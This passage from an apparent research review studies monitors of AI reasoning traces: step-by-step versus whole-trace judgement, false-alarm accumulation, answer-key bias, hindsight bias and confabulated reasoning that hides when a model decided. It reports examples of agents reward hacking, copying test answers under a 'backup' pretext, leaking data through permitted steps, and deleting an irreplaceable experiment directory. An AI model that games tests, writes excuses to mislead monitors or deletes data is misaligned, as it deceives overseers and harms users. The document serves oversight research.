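| Every step labelled, corrections count as right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Outcome-based, if some continuation reaches 62 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Contradicted later without acknowledgement | No | No | No | No |
| Decisive error | No | No | No | No |

Suppose the model had stopped at step 2 and answered 60. The labels for steps 1 and 2 in the first three rows would stay the same, but step 1 would become a decisive error. If the model had switched to 56 at step 3 without mentioning the change, step 1 would count as an unacknowledged contradiction. Only the last two conventions make the verdict on step 1 depend on what the model actually wrote next, while the outcome-based label depends on what it could have written.

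### Forbidden options that the agent considers, rejects or never carries out

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, studied a coding model that had learned in training to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers. A second model read the coding model's full responses and labeled passages of reasoning as either committing to an exploit or considering one. Arguing against an exploit counts as considering it. Step 3 of the coding trace would fall into the second group.

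An agent that rejects a forbidden option hasn't carried it out, but it may have been committed to it before changing its mind. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason in internal states instead of text, where researchers can follow the leading answer from step to step. In 32% of cases, one answer led for at least three steps in a row before another permanently replaced it. If written reasoning behaves similarly, a rejection at step 4 is evidence against a commitment at step 3 but does not rule it out. The agent also still knows about the forbidden option, so a monitor that drops its accusation may have reason to keep track of that option.

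In the reverse case, an agent announces a cheat but never carries it out. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested their monitor, which reads activations instead of text, on 553 responses. Fourteen of its alarms counted as false because the scoring covered only exploits in the final answer. In ten of the 14, the second model had marked passages about exploits in the reasoning. One of these responses committed to an exploit but ended before giving an answer. The alarm on that response is false only if the monitor is meant to detect submitted cheats rather than the intention to cheat.

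The same choice affects their main result. The monitor separated cheating passages from other text almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the test left out passages where the model only considers an exploit, along with commitments in responses that the rules had labelled honest. A monitor is most likely to misjudge these passages, and the score is weak evidence of how well it would handle them.

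A model's actions can also contradict its statements in innocent tasks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports three cases in which a model moving through a simple grid correctly stated that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. A monitor should treat a stated plan as strong but not conclusive evidence of what the agent will do.

### A harmless preparation with a later purpose

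Suppose an agent copies a folder of test answers to its workspace at step 4 and writes that the copy is a backup. At step 24, after repeated failures, it opens the copy and pastes in the answers. The correct answer to whether the copying contributed to cheating is no before step 24 and yes afterward.

Intent is harder to judge. The agent may have planned the cheat at step 4 and lied about the backup, or it may have wanted a backup, got stuck, and remembered the copy twenty steps later. Its actions are the same either way. A remark such as "now I can use the answers I saved for this" would suggest that it planned the cheat, and a monitor with a lag of twenty steps could take that remark into account. Without such a remark, the later theft is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because a stuck agent may use whatever is available.

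Activations could help, since they may change before the text does. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that, on average, the model's internal state moved towards patterns associated with exploits before the first passage that the second model labelled as cheating. However, they measured this only in responses that ended in cheating. The 73% figure from Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues is a reason to ask how often a similar shift occurs without cheating afterwards.

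A long delay does not always mean that the correct verdict has changed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose command to enter a code repository failed silently at step 2. Seeing no error message, the agent assumed the command had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble was an error at step 23 saying that the folder was not a repository. That error supplied the missing evidence that the agent's belief had been false since step 2, whereas opening the copied answers at step 24 changed what the earlier step had helped to bring about.

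### Permitted actions that together cross a boundary

Suppose an office assistant is allowed to save customer reports to shared folders and to open shared folders to outside partners. It saves a report to a shared folder at step 5 and opens that folder to a partner at step 12. Each action is allowed, but together they leak the report.

*SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines this kind of case formally. Write I for the user's instruction and o_1 to o_n for the observations the agent encounters. The test requires

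harm(I) = false, harm(o_i) = false for every i, and harm(I, o_1, ..., o_n) = true.

The harm appears only when the agent combines facts from different screens. Each task also has a harmless version that differs by one fact, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes similar failures in ordinary business workflows, where nobody is attacking the system and every component follows its own rules.

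Here it makes little sense to single out one step as the bad one. Step 5 was permitted and remains so, though it later contributes to a leak. Step 12 completes the violation, but only because of step 5. A monitor can catch this without waiting for later steps, because the prefix already contains both steps when the agent proposes step 12. Waiting would only allow the leak to happen. The monitor has to retain the earlier actions and judge the new one together with them.

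Measuring the share of bad steps can also hide such harm. One leak makes up 2% of a 50-step run but 0.5% of a 200-step run, although the damage is the same. *G-CARB* (2026) tested a safeguard that kept the share of harmful steps below a set limit, but the average harm per run still exceeded the separate limit set for it.

### How far annotators agree

In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, agreement was 85.9% on whether a trace contained an error but 43.4% on the exact step, or 64.3% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. Exploratory reasoning was the main source of disagreement. The researchers used the pilot to settle their rule for such reasoning, so these figures don't show how well people agree when they apply the finished rule.

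In the main study, physicists labelled many of the traces, and two language models separately debated all of them. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error for 79.3% of the traces that both had covered. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. This compares people with models, so it can't show how much the rule helped, but locating the error clearly remained difficult.

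Studies of agents report better agreement, usually measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. For the earliest decisive error, *TrajAudit* reports 0.78. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.674 on another with longer runs and more code.

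These numbers are not directly comparable with Yeadon's 43.4%, which is not corrected for chance. Agents' actions also leave visible results, while an error in advanced physics can be hard to recognise. Still, the agent studies give some reason to doubt that people always find it harder to judge what caused a failure than to judge what was false. Zhao and colleagues' two annotators reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but both reviewed the same draft by a language model, which may have made their labels more alike.

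### Judging a step as it stood or by what came of it

Rahman and colleagues argue that an error is still an error even if a later step makes up for it. They count a step as an error only if it is wrong when "judged on what the agent knew then and not in hindsight". It must also be a decision that changes something and leads the task away from a solution.

Recovery can be measured only if a mistake still counts as a mistake after the agent repairs it. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake, and Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. If repaired mistakes didn't count, an agent that often makes dangerous mistakes and catches them in time would also look as safe as one that never makes them.

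The opposing view is that a step has no settled meaning apart from what the agent does with it. A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational may begin by supposing that it is a fraction. The statement is false, but the writer makes it to refute it. Models often leave out the word "suppose", and then only the later steps show whether a line was a claim, a guess or an assumption. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that one error spoils a chain of reasoning only if the model never revises earlier steps. For models that do, it proposes judging the reasoning as it currently stands, as a network of claims that the model can add to or delete from, so that a deleted claim no longer counts against the argument.

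Reasoning models often recheck or revise earlier steps, even when those steps are correct. In an experiment in *QFFT, Question-Free Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Reasoning* (2025), a small reasoning model continued passages of reasoning. It began to check or revise after 71.2% of the passages with errors, but also after 42.6% of the correct ones. Seeing the model do this therefore multiplies the odds of an earlier error by only about 1.7, which would raise a 50% probability to 63%. A monitor can't assume that every step the model revisits was wrong.

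The second view is right about what a step contributes and is a useful warning against reading every line as an assertion, but it goes too far when applied to whether a step is false. "Wait, 7 × 8 is 56" is a correction only because the earlier line already contained a different claim.

Which view is better depends on what the verdict is for. A monitor that blocks actions has to judge from the prefix, so it should estimate what the agent is likely to do next. An agent's accurate remark that a database is unlocked may be a reason to stop it, but a false equation it has already corrected is not. The potential defined by Bachmann and colleagues is the right kind of measure for this, but sampling 128 continuations for every step would take a lot of compute. Forecasts that use less compute can be poor. When Zhao and colleagues gave a monitor only the beginning of each run, it flagged at most 8.7%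 of failures while the agent could still recover.

Judging steps in hindsight is useful for diagnosis, because an engineer wants to know which change would have prevented the failure. Marking a single step may not be enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the first deviation that led to a failure from the step whose correction would have avoided it, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) also records when the agent first recognises that it has failed. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, half of the decisive errors had occurred by step 7, but half of the failures did not become visible until about step 16. An engineer who started from the first error message would often be looking too late in the run.

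For training labels, it is best to judge each step on its own merits and give credit for corrections. Yang and colleagues tested three process reward models, which score reasoning step by step, on solutions with correct final answers. The models accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions without errors, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those in which the solver made and then corrected a mistake. A model trained on such scores could learn that admitting a mistake lowers its score. Outcome-based labels have the opposite fault, because they can mark a false step as right when the model tends to correct it later.

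Holding an agent accountable requires judging its fault by what it had reason to believe when it acted, and the damage by what followed. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the data was still lost. Finding fault with the deletion doesn't require hindsight, because the agent could have checked what the directory contained. By contrast, in the case of the copied test answers, an investigator may use step 24 to find out what the agent was planning at step 4, although copying the answers does not by itself prove that the backup was a pretext.

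## An experiment comparing step-by-step and whole-trace judgement

Yeadon and colleagues gave the same monitors the same solutions both one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and as complete traces. They counted only false claims as errors, so the correct verdict on a step is the same either way. Any difference in scores must therefore come from a difference in the monitors' judgements.

The researchers chose physics mistakes because models rarely misbehave on demand, and planted flaws may not resemble the ones models make on their own. None of the solvers was trying to fool a monitor, so the results are weak evidence about deceptive agents.

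### The traces and their labels

The researchers started with 228 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions. They removed questions that had images, lacked an exact answer, or tested recall more than reasoning, which left 99. They used nine of these in a pilot and dropped another 11 that turned out to be ill-posed or to have several defensible answers, leaving 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 79 in numbered steps, producing 237 traces.

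Physicists labelled 174 of these traces. In the models' separate debate over all 237, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled each trace independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading everything. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels, settling disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. The final labels were:

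- 130 traces with a right answer and no error
- 83 traces with a wrong answer and an error in the reasoning
- 24 traces with a right answer and an error in the reasoning

The monitors therefore had 107 faulty traces to find. The labels for the 24 hidden errors are the least certain, because the lead author had to decide 16 of them.

### What the monitors saw

Eight models served as monitors under several conditions:

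- **One step at a time.** The monitor saw the problem and the solution up to step k, and said whether step k introduced the first error. It gave a separate verdict for every step. One flag was enough to flag the trace, and the earliest flagged step counted as the location.
- **Whole trace, no answer key.** The monitor read everything and gave one verdict, with a location if it found an error.
- **Whole trace, unverified answer.** The monitor also saw the correct answer, with a warning that it might be wrong.
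- **Whole trace, trusted answer.** The monitor saw the correct answer and learned that it was correct. The prompt warned that a solution can reach the right answer through a false step.
- **Revision.** The monitor saw its own verdict from the condition without a key, then the trusted answer, and could change its mind. In a control version, it could reconsider without seeing the answer.

The first condition is online monitoring, with a lag of zero. In the second, the lag extends to the end of the trace. The monitors differed widely even when they all read the whole trace without a key:

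| Monitor | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the best recall because it flagged almost everything. Six of the eight monitors had a balanced accuracy below 0.65, so averages over all eight mostly reflect weak monitors.

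### Reading the whole trace helped a little

On average, the monitors did worse when they judged one step at a time than when they judged the whole trace. Their balanced accuracy was 0.614, compared with 0.637 for the whole trace. Exact localisation was 0.196 compared with 0.261, and the miss rate was 0.422 compared with 0.383. Across the 107 faulty traces, the average monitor missed about four fewer errors when it read the whole trace, and it located about seven more.

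The monitors were better at locating the faulty step when they read the whole trace, but only partly because they flagged more faulty traces. Among the faulty traces they flagged, they named the right step roughly 34% of the time when judging step by step and 42% when reading the whole trace.

The evidence for better detection is weaker than the evidence for better localisation. The 95% interval for whole-trace balanced accuracy (0.605 to 0.666) includes the step-by-step figure, while the interval for whole-trace localisation (0.212 to 0.312) excludes the corresponding step-by-step figure. Yeadon and colleagues give no interval for the differences between the two conditions, which would be a better test because both conditions used the same traces.

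The two conditions differed in more than access to later context, so even a precisely measured difference between them would not show how much that context helps. The step-by-step monitor had to examine each step separately, which may have made it read more carefully. It also gave about a dozen verdicts on a typical trace instead of one, which took more compute and created more chances for a false alarm.

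The step-by-step prompt also told the monitor to assume that earlier steps had already been checked. If it detected at step 7 that step 2 was false, it had no way to report this. The same was true of the monitor that scored only the newest step in the two-state example.

Some of these differences could have helped the step-by-step monitors and others could have hurt them, so the benefit of later context may be larger or smaller than the gap in the scores. Yeadon and colleagues treat the gap as a sign that online monitoring can be harder than whole-trace tests suggest, but not as an estimate of how much harder.

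### How false alarms accumulate

If a monitor wrongly flags each clean step with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it flags a clean trace of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of steps and its errors are independent, it flags a clean 50-step trace 64% of the time, since 0.98^50 is about 0.36. To flag only 5% of such traces, it would need a rate of about 0.1% per step. Assuming independence makes this calculation somewhat pessimistic, because a monitor that misunderstands a formula may flag every step that uses it, so its wrong flags fall on fewer traces. In the extreme case, a monitor with a 2% rate would flag every step in 2% of the clean traces and none in the rest.

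In the step-by-step condition, specificity ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.967 for Fable 5. If clean solutions had about ten steps, the median for traces with hidden errors, and mistakes were independent, DeepSeek would wrongly flag about 16% of steps and Fable 5 about 0.3%. At those rates, DeepSeek would flag nearly all clean 50-step traces, and Fable 5 would flag about 15% of them. A monitor that does very well on short physics solutions could therefore interrupt a long agent run fairly often.

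However, accumulated false alarms don't explain why the step-by-step scores were lower. With the whole trace, the same two monitors had specificities of 0.078 and 0.961, so both raised slightly fewer false alarms when judging step by step. The averages point the same way. A miss rate of 0.422 means a recall of about 0.578, and a balanced accuracy of 0.614 then requires a specificity of about

2 × 0.614 − 0.578 = 0.650.

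The whole-trace average was 0.655. On these short traces, almost all of the loss came from missed errors. One possible reason is that the step-by-step prompt covered only whether the newest step introduced the first error, and the monitors answered yes less readily to this narrower question.

An operator can also prevent false alarms from accumulating by choosing the threshold for whole traces. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a false alarm whenever a monitor flags a safe trace at any step. They then use traces with known outcomes to find the most sensitive threshold that keeps this rate below a chosen limit ε. If the threshold flags m of n safe traces, their simpler rule requires

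(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 199 safe traces and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The extra 1 allows for the chance that the sample was unusually easy. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) similarly sets its threshold from the highest score that each successful run reaches at any step.

Both methods control the average false-alarm rate across the operator's mix of traces. With a fixed threshold, a long trace is still more likely to set off a false alarm than a short one. The limit on false alarms may also fail if new traces differ from those used to set the threshold. A stricter threshold makes the monitor miss more faults, so controlling false alarms this way doesn't make step-by-step judgement more accurate.

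### What a trusted answer changed

Seeing the correct answer improved the scores much more than seeing the later steps did.

| Condition | Balanced accuracy | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole trace, no answer key | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Whole trace, unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Whole trace, trusted answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Revision after a first verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

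But a program could beat all of these balanced accuracies without reading the reasoning or locating any error, by flagging a trace whenever the final answer differs from the key. It would catch all 83 wrong-answer traces, miss the 24 hidden errors and raise no false alarms. Its recall would be 83/107 = 0.776 and its specificity would be 1, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

The monitors' gains followed the same pattern. When monitors were given a trusted answer, their recall on wrong-answer traces rose by 0.299 on average. On the 24 hidden errors, recall changed by −0.083 (interval −0.196 to +0.030). The sample is too small to show that the answer made monitors worse at finding hidden errors, but there is no sign that it helped. Among traces with right answers, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597, because the monitors accepted more clean traces but also more traces with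 hidden errors.

After seeing the answer, monitors flagged an average of 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the hidden errors they had passed. Seeing the answer also led them to correctly withdraw 41% of their flags on clean traces and wrongly withdraw 19% of their flags on hidden errors. The withdrawal figures are what remained after subtracting the withdrawals that occurred when monitors reconsidered without the answer.

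With the trusted answer, the monitors missed 16.5% of faulty traces instead of 38.3%, but they placed the flag after the true first error in 34.7% of cases, up from 20.9%. They may have worked backward from the trace's wrong conclusion and stopped before reaching the first error, though the experiment can't confirm this.

To test the answer's influence directly, Yeadon and colleagues kept each trace the same and changed only the key. They used seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because they couldn't fix the randomness of its output. For 82 wrong-answer traces, they presented the solver's wrong answer as the trusted key. The flagging rate fell by 0.659 compared with the true key, to 0.389 below the rate with no key. In 177 cases, a monitor had named the exact faulty step without a key. Monitors cleared the trace in 98 of these cases when given the false key, compared with only two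 when given the true key.

In the reverse test, the researchers used 50 clean traces and presented a wrong answer from another model as the trusted one. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 cases where a monitor newly flagged a trace, it blamed a step in the middle of a sound argument. The monitors had taken the mismatch with the trusted answer as proof of an error and then found a step to blame.

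The false key also misled more capable models. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the wrong-answer traces without a key but 27% with the false one, and Fable 5 went from 83% to 19%. Trusting a key is not irrational in itself, since a reliable key is good evidence about whether a solution contains an error, but real keys can be wrong. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and judged the official answer incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them. They corrected the answers for the questions they kept.

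These results apply to hindsight only by analogy, because an answer key comes from outside the trace, while later steps come from the same solver and may repeat its earlier mistakes. The whole-trace monitors without a key had already read all the later reasoning, including the solver's final answer. The false keys show that a monitor can judge a step by how well the ending matches what the monitor expects. The solver's later text may also mislead a monitor, but this experiment doesn't test that.

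### Other comparisons of partial and complete traces

No published study appears to have varied only the lag between a reasoning step and the monitor's judgement of it. The closest studies have conflicting results on whether reading more of the trace helps, and each also changed something else.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well models could find the decisive error in logs of failed runs by teams of agents. One method gave the model the whole log at once. The other gave it the log step by step and stopped at the first step it flagged as the error. When GPT-4o was not given the task's correct answer, the step-by-step method identified the exact step in 15.3% of logs from automatically built teams and 8.8% of logs from a hand-built team, compared with 13.5% and 3.5% for the whole-log method. The step-by-step method was also more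 accurate on both groups when the model had the correct answer. Yeadon found the reverse for localisation.

The whole-log method was better at finding the general area of the error. It named the responsible agent in 51–55% of cases, compared with 26–35% for step-by-step reading. On the hand-built team's logs, it came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, compared with 34%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to pick out one detail from a long text. But both methods performed poorly. Without the correct answer, neither matched the 19% that random guessing would achieve on the logs from automatically built teams.

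*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with three judge models on five sets of runs. Step-by-step reading did better in 11 of the 15 combinations. On the largest set, GPT-4o located 44.5% of errors when reading step by step and 28.4% when reading the whole log at once, while a much smaller DeepSeek model located 9.0% step by step and 22.0% at once. The better method can therefore depend on the judge model. Whole-log reading can fail when the later consequences of a mistake look worse than the mistake itself.

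Every run in both studies had failed, and the judges only had to locate the failure, so neither study could measure false alarms. The judges also looked for the decisive error, while Yeadon's monitors looked for the first false claim.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect unsafe agent runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 out of 100 on complete runs but 64.4 on runs cut off just after the first risky action. The score was the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs, where F1 combines precision and recall. The complete runs included 400 unsafe and 136 safe ones, while the shortened test had 400 of each, and this difference alone can alter the score. The researchers also planted one to three risky steps in each unsafe run, so a complete run could contain more faults to notice as well as more evidence about the first one.

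In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much of each run the detectors saw, keeping the runs, labels and detectors the same. They measured the probability that a detector scores a random failed run above a random successful one. For one detector on coding agents, this probability rose from 0.742 after a quarter of the run to 0.804 at the end. These detectors used features such as run length and the links between steps, and did not judge whether any particular step was wrong.

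The coding results are also confounded by run length. Failed runs tended to be shorter, and a quarter of a short run is shorter than a quarter of a long one, so the length of the excerpt indicates how long the full run will be. That information isn't available during live monitoring. A detector that used only length reached 0.794 after a quarter of the run. A test of delayed judgement should count the lag in steps, so that the cut-off doesn't depend on the run's final length.

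*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) comes closer to judging individual steps with hindsight. Its model scores each step by reading the solution both left to right and right to left, so later steps can inform the scores of earlier ones. It consistently outperformed scorers that read only left to right. But the second reading changes the scorer as well as the evidence, so the gains may not come from the later steps alone. The comparison also doesn't test scoring a step after seeing only some of the steps that follow it.

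*Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) tested monitors on agents that operate a computer through its screen. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor caught more harmful runs when it read the whole run than when it scored every step. However, the step-by-step monitor also had to raise its alarm before the harm was complete.

### A test that varies only the lag

A matched experiment would have a monitor judge the same step several times, showing it more of the later steps each time. In every trial, the monitor would judge whether, for example, step 4 of a solution contains a false claim. It would read up to step 4 in one trial, up to steps 5, 6 and 9 in separate trials, and the whole trace in the last. The monitor, its settings and the rest of the prompt would stay the same, with no answer key. The monitor would give every step one score at each lag (the number of later steps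 shown), so each lag would involve the same number of decisions.

The researchers would then set a separate threshold for each lag so that the monitor flagged at least one step in, say, 5% of clean traces. Otherwise, a monitor might catch more errors at a longer lag only because reading more text made it flag more steps, correct or not. Schirmer and colleagues compared two monitors of mathematical solutions at the same false-alarm limit, about 30%. A process reward model caught more than 90% of wrong answers, while a monitor using the solver's own word probabilities caught about half.

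The comparison should use the same steps at every lag. Only early steps have many steps after them, so averaging over all available steps would compare early errors at long lags with errors from a mix of positions at short lags. That matters because errors are harder to find at some positions than at others. When *TrajAudit* diagnosed complete runs of coding agents, it located 54–57% of decisive errors in the middle of the run but only 19–26% of those in the first fifth. Early errors had the most text after them but little correct behaviour before them for contrast.

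Longer prompts can also make a monitor less accurate, even when the added text is useful. As a control, the researchers could replace the later steps with an equal amount of text from a solution to another problem. If recall rose with the real continuation and fell with the unrelated text, they could separate the benefit of the evidence from the harm of a longer prompt.

Yeadon's 130 clean traces would be too few to set a precise threshold, because a 5% false-alarm rate would depend on six or seven of them. The uncertainty should also be calculated by question, as Yeadon and colleagues did, because three solutions to the same problem are not independent. Their code and labels are public, but the trace text is not, so another team would probably have to collect and label new solutions.

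## How later text can mislead a monitor

People and language models can let the end of a trace bias their judgment of a much earlier step, mistake a justification for a reason, or overlook an important line in a long text. An ideal reader would never do worse on average by reading more, because it would give every new sentence the right weight. If developers reward a model for getting past its monitor, the model can also learn to write whatever satisfies the monitor.

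### Knowing how the trace ended

The classic experiment on hindsight is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Five groups of students read the same account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group didn't know how the conflict ended. Fischhoff told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

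| Outcome | Estimate without knowing the ending | Estimate by the group told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Every group thought its own ending had been more likely than the uninformed group did. The groups also disagreed about which facts in the account mattered.

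Some of this rise is reasonable, because an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. Suppose someone considers every degree of bias in a coin equally likely, then tosses it once. If it lands heads, their best estimate of its chance of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Fischhoff's second experiment ruled out this explanation. He asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, so the right answer was whatever uninformed people had said. They still overestimated the outcome's likelihood, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

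FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the work, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people. One of the failures was a preregistered 2025 study, which concluded that the original was hard to replicate. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the successful replication covers the version that matters most for monitors, in which the reader tries to ignore the ending.

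Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five studies. In one case, a surgeon could offer a man with heart disease an operation that would relieve his pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but killed 8% of patients. The man recovered in some versions and died in others. Students rated such decisions as better thought out when they ended well, even though they understood that they had all the information available to the decision maker. When asked, they said that outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey suggested that a bad outcome makes the arguments against the decision more noticeable.

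Both errors could affect a monitor that rereads step 3 of the coding trace, where the agent remarks that it could special-case two dates. If the agent later cheats, the monitor may conclude that the agent had obviously decided to cheat by step 3. It may also judge the same remark more harshly than it would in the honest ending.

The ending should change a monitor's estimate of whether an agent had already decided to cheat at an earlier step, but only by a limited amount. Suppose 100 agents write step 3, and 20 of them have already decided to cheat. Of those 20, 18 go on to cheat, and another 20 agents decide to cheat later and do so. Of the 38 agents that cheat, 18 had decided by step 3, so learning that an agent cheated should raise the probability of an earlier decision from 20% to about 47%. A monitor that raises it to 90% gives the ending far too much weight.

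The psychological experiments don't show how large either bias is in a language model. The closest evidence is the physics experiment with false answer keys, where monitors judged faulty steps correct and sound ones wrong to fit the key. This is a good reason to expect similar errors when monitors see later text, although an answer key from a trusted source is a stronger cue than the end of the agent's own trace.

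A person who has learned the outcome can't forget it, but an operator can send the prefix to a fresh copy of the monitor that hasn't seen the ending. The operator should record that copy's score before showing a monitor the later text, then ask it to revise the score and name the new evidence that justifies the change. In the physics experiment, monitors that gave a first verdict before seeing the trusted key located errors slightly more often, though they also withdrew some correct flags.

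Another remedy is to hide the outcome but show the later reasoning. In the coding trace, the monitor would read steps 4 and 5 but not the test results or the closing message. This helps the monitor judge whether a step was at fault, but not what the step contributed to. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that telling the monitor to ignore the ending would work less well.

An operator can also measure the bias by copying Fischhoff's design. The monitor would judge step 3 once with the honest ending attached and once with the cheating one. Its verdict on whether the step contains a false statement should not change.

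### Text written after the decision

Later reasoning can mislead even a reader who doesn't know the outcome, because the model may have decided before writing the text that appears to lead to its decision. Li, Yang and colleagues looked for such cases in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they decoded the model's internal state to measure the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They counted the model as committed when this probability exceeded 30%, and checked whether the written text had reached the answer yet.

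The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement varied by task, from 4% for one model on a planning test to just over 90% for two models on other problems. In one planning example, a 32-billion-parameter model had committed to its answer by the first step but kept writing as if it were still working it out. Li and colleagues classified 58% of the mismatches they detected as "confabulated steps", where the text continues but the internal probability barely changes.

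To test whether such text helps the model answer correctly, they cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. If the model still needed the rest of its reasoning, the cut should lower its accuracy. They compared each cut with two others in the same trace, one a step or two away and one at a random step. They used only traces with a single type of mismatch.

| Where they cut | Traces | Accuracy compared with a nearby cut | Accuracy compared with a random cut |
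|---|---|---|---|
| At a confabulated step | 2,088 | +2.8 points | +7.8 points |
| At a sudden jump in internal probability | 410 | +4.6 points | +16.1 points |
| Where the internal answer and the text strongly disagreed | 38 | −5.3 points (not significant) | −5.3 points (not significant) |

The first row fits the idea that the model no longer needed to write, but the comparison with a random cut overstates the evidence. Li and colleagues chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer had the highest internal probability, while a random cut could fall before the model had found the answer. The comparison with a nearby cut is fairer and shows a much smaller effect.

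That effect also depends on the task. Cutting at a confabulated step raised accuracy by 8.0 points on a test of logical deduction and 4.5 points on a broad knowledge test. It made almost no difference on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. On one logic test, accuracy fell by 4.5 points, though that could be chance. Among the model sizes tested, the effect was clear only at 12 to 14 billion parameters.

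In the second row, cutting at the jump in internal probability helped, although the researchers had expected it to hurt. They had predicted that the jump would mark hidden reasoning that the model still needed to write out. They now think it marks when the model finishes settling on its answer. In a follow-up on 73 traces, cutting just after the jump gave accuracy 16.4 points higher than cutting just before it, which supports the new explanation, but the sample is small. The third row has too few traces to support a conclusion.

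In a second test, Li and colleagues replaced text instead of cutting it. In each of 1,733 traces, they swapped one confabulated step for text of the same length from an unrelated trace. Accuracy barely changed (−0.2 points), while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. Together, the tests are good evidence that models write some text they don't need on problems with simple answers. They don't show this for hard problems, and they provide little evidence about decisions to misbehave. The method measures only the probability of the correct answer, so it can't directly show a model settling on a wrong one.

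Such text can mislead a monitor mainly about when and why the agent made a decision. In the cheating ending, the agent writes at step 4 that changing the shared table might break other functions, and adopts the special case at step 5. A reader would take step 4 as the reason for step 5. But if the agent had already settled on the special case at step 3, step 4 is an excuse, and a monitor that accepts that reason will date the decision too late and judge the agent's motive too favorably. The text can still expose the cheat, because it describes the decision even if the agent made it earlier.

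Reading more carefully may not be enough to tell an excuse from a reason. Li and colleagues gave three language-model judges only the written text. The judges mostly agreed with one another, but they put 82% of the cases they examined in a different category from the one the internal measurements supported. Agreement among monitors that read the same text is therefore weak evidence that they have interpreted it correctly.

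The best check is to remove the doubtful remark and see what the agent does. An investigator could cut off the coding trace before step 4, let the agent continue many times, and count how often it adopts the special case. If it does so just as often in runs where it never mentions the other functions, the remark probably wasn't the reason. This takes a lot of compute, so it suits investigations better than live monitoring.

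Li and colleagues also found that their two measures agreed less where written reasoning improved the model's accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and task). Much of this result came from the planning test, and a second statistical test didn't confirm it. The result still shows that reasoning can be useful to the model without revealing when the model settled on its answer.

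### Losing the evidence in a long trace

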